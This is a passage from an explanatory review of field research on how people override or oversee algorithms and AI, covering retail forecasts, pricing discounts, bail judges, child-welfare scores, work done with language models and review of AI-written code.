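Adjustments improve accuracy only if, for each unit of change, the original forecast was off by more than half a unit in that direction on average. A merchant with useful information can therefore still make forecasts worse by overreacting to it. For example, if demand will be 105, a merchant may rightly sense that a forecast of 100 is too low. Raising it to 108 reduces the error from 5 to 3, but raising it to 112 increases the error to 7.

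In the experiment, the variance of the changes was 2,361 and their covariance with the errors was −2,065. The changes therefore lowered the variance of the error by 2 × 2,065 − 2,361, or about 1,770. On average, each unit of change offset about 0.87 units of error (2,065 / 2,361), more than the half unit needed to lower the variance.

An earlier experiment at a car-parts retailer had a different result. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), merchants significantly reduced profit when they overrode the decisions of a data-driven tool. They did better than the tool only on products in the growth stage. One possible reason is that a merchant who corrects a forecast leaves the algorithm to do the calculation that follows, while one who overrides the decision takes over both the forecast and the calculation. But no experiment has compared the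 two kinds of correction directly, and the retailers' tools may have differed in other ways.

### Blocking some overrides at random

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at Zalando, a large European online fashion shop where an algorithm sets most discounts and managers can override them. Managers proposed changes as usual, and the researchers blocked some of them at random. This dealt more directly with the fact that managers choose which cases to change, because the researchers could compare products where an override took effect with similar products where it didn't.

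The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and included only overrides that a company formula predicted would do badly. The formula compared the profit margin that the company's system forecast for the manager's price with its forecast for the algorithm's price. Blocking these overrides significantly increased profit, and the benefit was largest for the overrides predicted to do worst.

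The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override in the treatment group. This time revenue fell and profit did not change significantly. The overrides differed in their effect on profit, however, and those that the formula rated highly had increased it. Blocking only the low-rated ones again seemed to help, but the effect in this smaller group was not significant.

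The managers specialise in narrow categories such as men's outdoor sportswear, and can spot a new trend before it appears in the sales data. But they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can set a different one for each. A manager may be right that a boot has gone out of fashion and still set the wrong discount in some countries. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando, which gave them unusual access but also a stake in the result.

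### Bail decisions

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large US city, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The judges see an algorithm's scores for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or face a new arrest. They also see its recommendation, which they often override.

A judge may override the algorithm because the judge assesses the defendant's risk differently, or because the judge is stricter or more lenient about risk in general. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who releases 80% of defendants with a policy of releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If the judge predicts risk better than the algorithm, there will be less misconduct among the defendants the judge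 releases than among those the policy would release.

Judges are hard to compare with the algorithm because it would have released some people whom they detained, and nobody can observe what those people would have done if released. Depending on whether researchers assume the best or the worst about how everyone in detention would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

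The researchers solved this by comparing judges, since the court assigned cases almost at random and each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants. Suppose that among defendants with low scores, a strict judge releases 60%, of whom 12% commit misconduct. A second judge releases 80%, of whom 14% commit misconduct, and a lenient one releases 95%, of whom 15.5% do. Extending a straight line through these points to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 16% for the whole group. The estimate depends on extending the line correctly, but the researchers got similar results with several methods.

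On average, judges' overrides of the algorithm increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

### What the better judges knew

The best judges differed from the others mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and used the information it already had, such as criminal history, in much the same way. In a survey about setting money bail, the best judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race.

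The less accurate judges also reacted more to striking events. After hearing a case in which someone was arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they became more likely to detain other defendants with low risk scores. This change did not detectably improve their results. The evidence on judges' reasons is weaker than the evidence on their performance, because judges may not accurately report what influences them.

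A court would have trouble picking out the good judges in advance. The better and worse judges had similar demographics, politics and experience, although the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The court would need to measure each judge's record, and the same is probably true of reviewers in other fields.

Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. The results fit the idea that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it.

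### Faulty scores in child welfare

Staff who answer a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls the county should investigate. Since 2016 a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. A technical fault made the tool calculate some scores from wrong inputs, often zeros in place of the real values. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether staff followed wrong scores.

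Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even in the highest-risk cases, where a call worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation. Nobody had told them about the fault, but they had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves. For example, if the tool had missed a parent's criminal record, a call worker could still find it.

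This is encouraging evidence that people at work can catch a machine's errors, but it doesn't show that their decisions were more accurate overall. The researchers called a score wrong if it differed from the one the tool should have displayed, regardless of whether it predicted what happened to the child. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. Some differed only because information about the adults involved had changed since the call, so not every difference was an error that staff could have caught.

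The bail study and the call worker study tested different tasks, so they don't show that call workers are better reviewers than judges. The judges had to predict better than an algorithm that was working properly, while the call workers had to notice when a score didn't fit records they could read. The call workers' task was easier and closer to checking a concept value.

### Do people waste the quality of stronger models?

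A trial at Yale University appears to show that human involvement can cancel out progress in AI. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to do tasks such as revising a report or evaluating a supplier's contract. Some worked alone and others with one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7.

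On tasks that needed only analysis and writing, people scored 3.52 alone and 4.34 with a model's help. Models working alone scored higher when more computing power had been used to train them, and the best averaged more than 6. But people averaged about 4.35 whether they worked with a strong model or a weak one, so they improved on the weak models' answers and seemed to make the strong models' answers worse.

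Merali concludes that participants "actively degrade" the output of the strongest models, but the experiment can't establish that because participants didn't review a finished answer. They did the task themselves and decided what to ask a chatbot, and the researcher separately collected the answers the models produced alone. A participant who asked for help with one paragraph and wrote the rest never had a full model answer that would have scored 6.

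The result is more puzzling because participants earned $15 for an acceptable answer and another $15 if it scored at least 5, so anyone with a very good answer on the screen had a strong reason to submit it. Perhaps they didn't ask the model for a complete answer, or couldn't tell that its answer was better than their own. To find out how much damage reviewers do, a researcher would have to give people the model's full answer and record what they changed.

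The trial shows that access to a better model doesn't automatically lead to better work. Newer models did make people faster, with each year of progress cutting the time per task by about 8%. All the models dated from 2025 or earlier. Participants used them through a text-only chat, whereas agents that complete a whole task on their own leave people with a job closer to review.

### Reviewing code that AI wrote

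Software developers already oversee AI agents every day. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers oversaw their agents by setting limits before giving an instruction, planning the work with the agent, watching it as it ran, and reviewing the code afterwards.

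Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found it hard to review code they hadn't written, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Relying on tests saves time, but a test can only catch the faults its author thought of. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. The interviews can't show how many errors this lets through.

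A much larger study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), tracked code review at a mid-sized software company as AI wrote more of the code. It covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked developers to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The researchers attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI and can't say how much of the rest was due to AI.

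The number of people reviewing code grew more slowly than the number of changes, so each had about twice as many to review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

Nearly all of the decline was in reviews where someone wrote a comment, which could greatly reduce how many faults people catch. Suppose faults are spread evenly across changes, and reviewers find half of the faults in changes they comment on and none in changes they approve silently. Human review would then have caught about 20% of faults before and 11% after.

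But the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-written change than to submit a new feature. This may be because automated review caught the faults that people used to catch, or because human review had never prevented many reversals.

The measure may also have missed damage, because developers reverse a change only if someone notices a serious problem and decides that undoing it is the best fix. Code that is slow, insecure or hard to maintain can stay in place for years. The company may also have used AI for safer changes. He and colleagues consider their results evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out problems that take longer to appear.

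Review has also become less common elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations involved in AI. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use were reviewed by someone other than the author, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may reflect which contributors use AI most rather than how reviewers treat AI-written code. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

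*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made with AI were closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The opposite was true of changes made without AI. Reviewers would presumably catch more errors by checking newcomers' changes more closely than core members', since newcomers are less likely to know what a change might break.

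### Teams compared with the better of the two

These workplaces differ in their tasks, models and people, so an average over many comparisons is useful. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

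The average combines gains and losses. The combination tended to beat both the person and the AI when people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better, as expected from the break-even condition. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, and results were significantly better for tasks where people created something, such as a text.

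Comparing people who work with AI against the better of the two alone sets a demanding standard. Organisations often don't know in advance whether their staff or their model will do better, and picking the winner after an experiment slightly overstates how good it is, because luck contributes to winning. The experiments also date from 2023 or earlier, and most let people use the AI's answer however they liked instead of asking them to correct its reasoning. Few participants had the kind of private information that helped the spare-parts merchants and the best bail judges.
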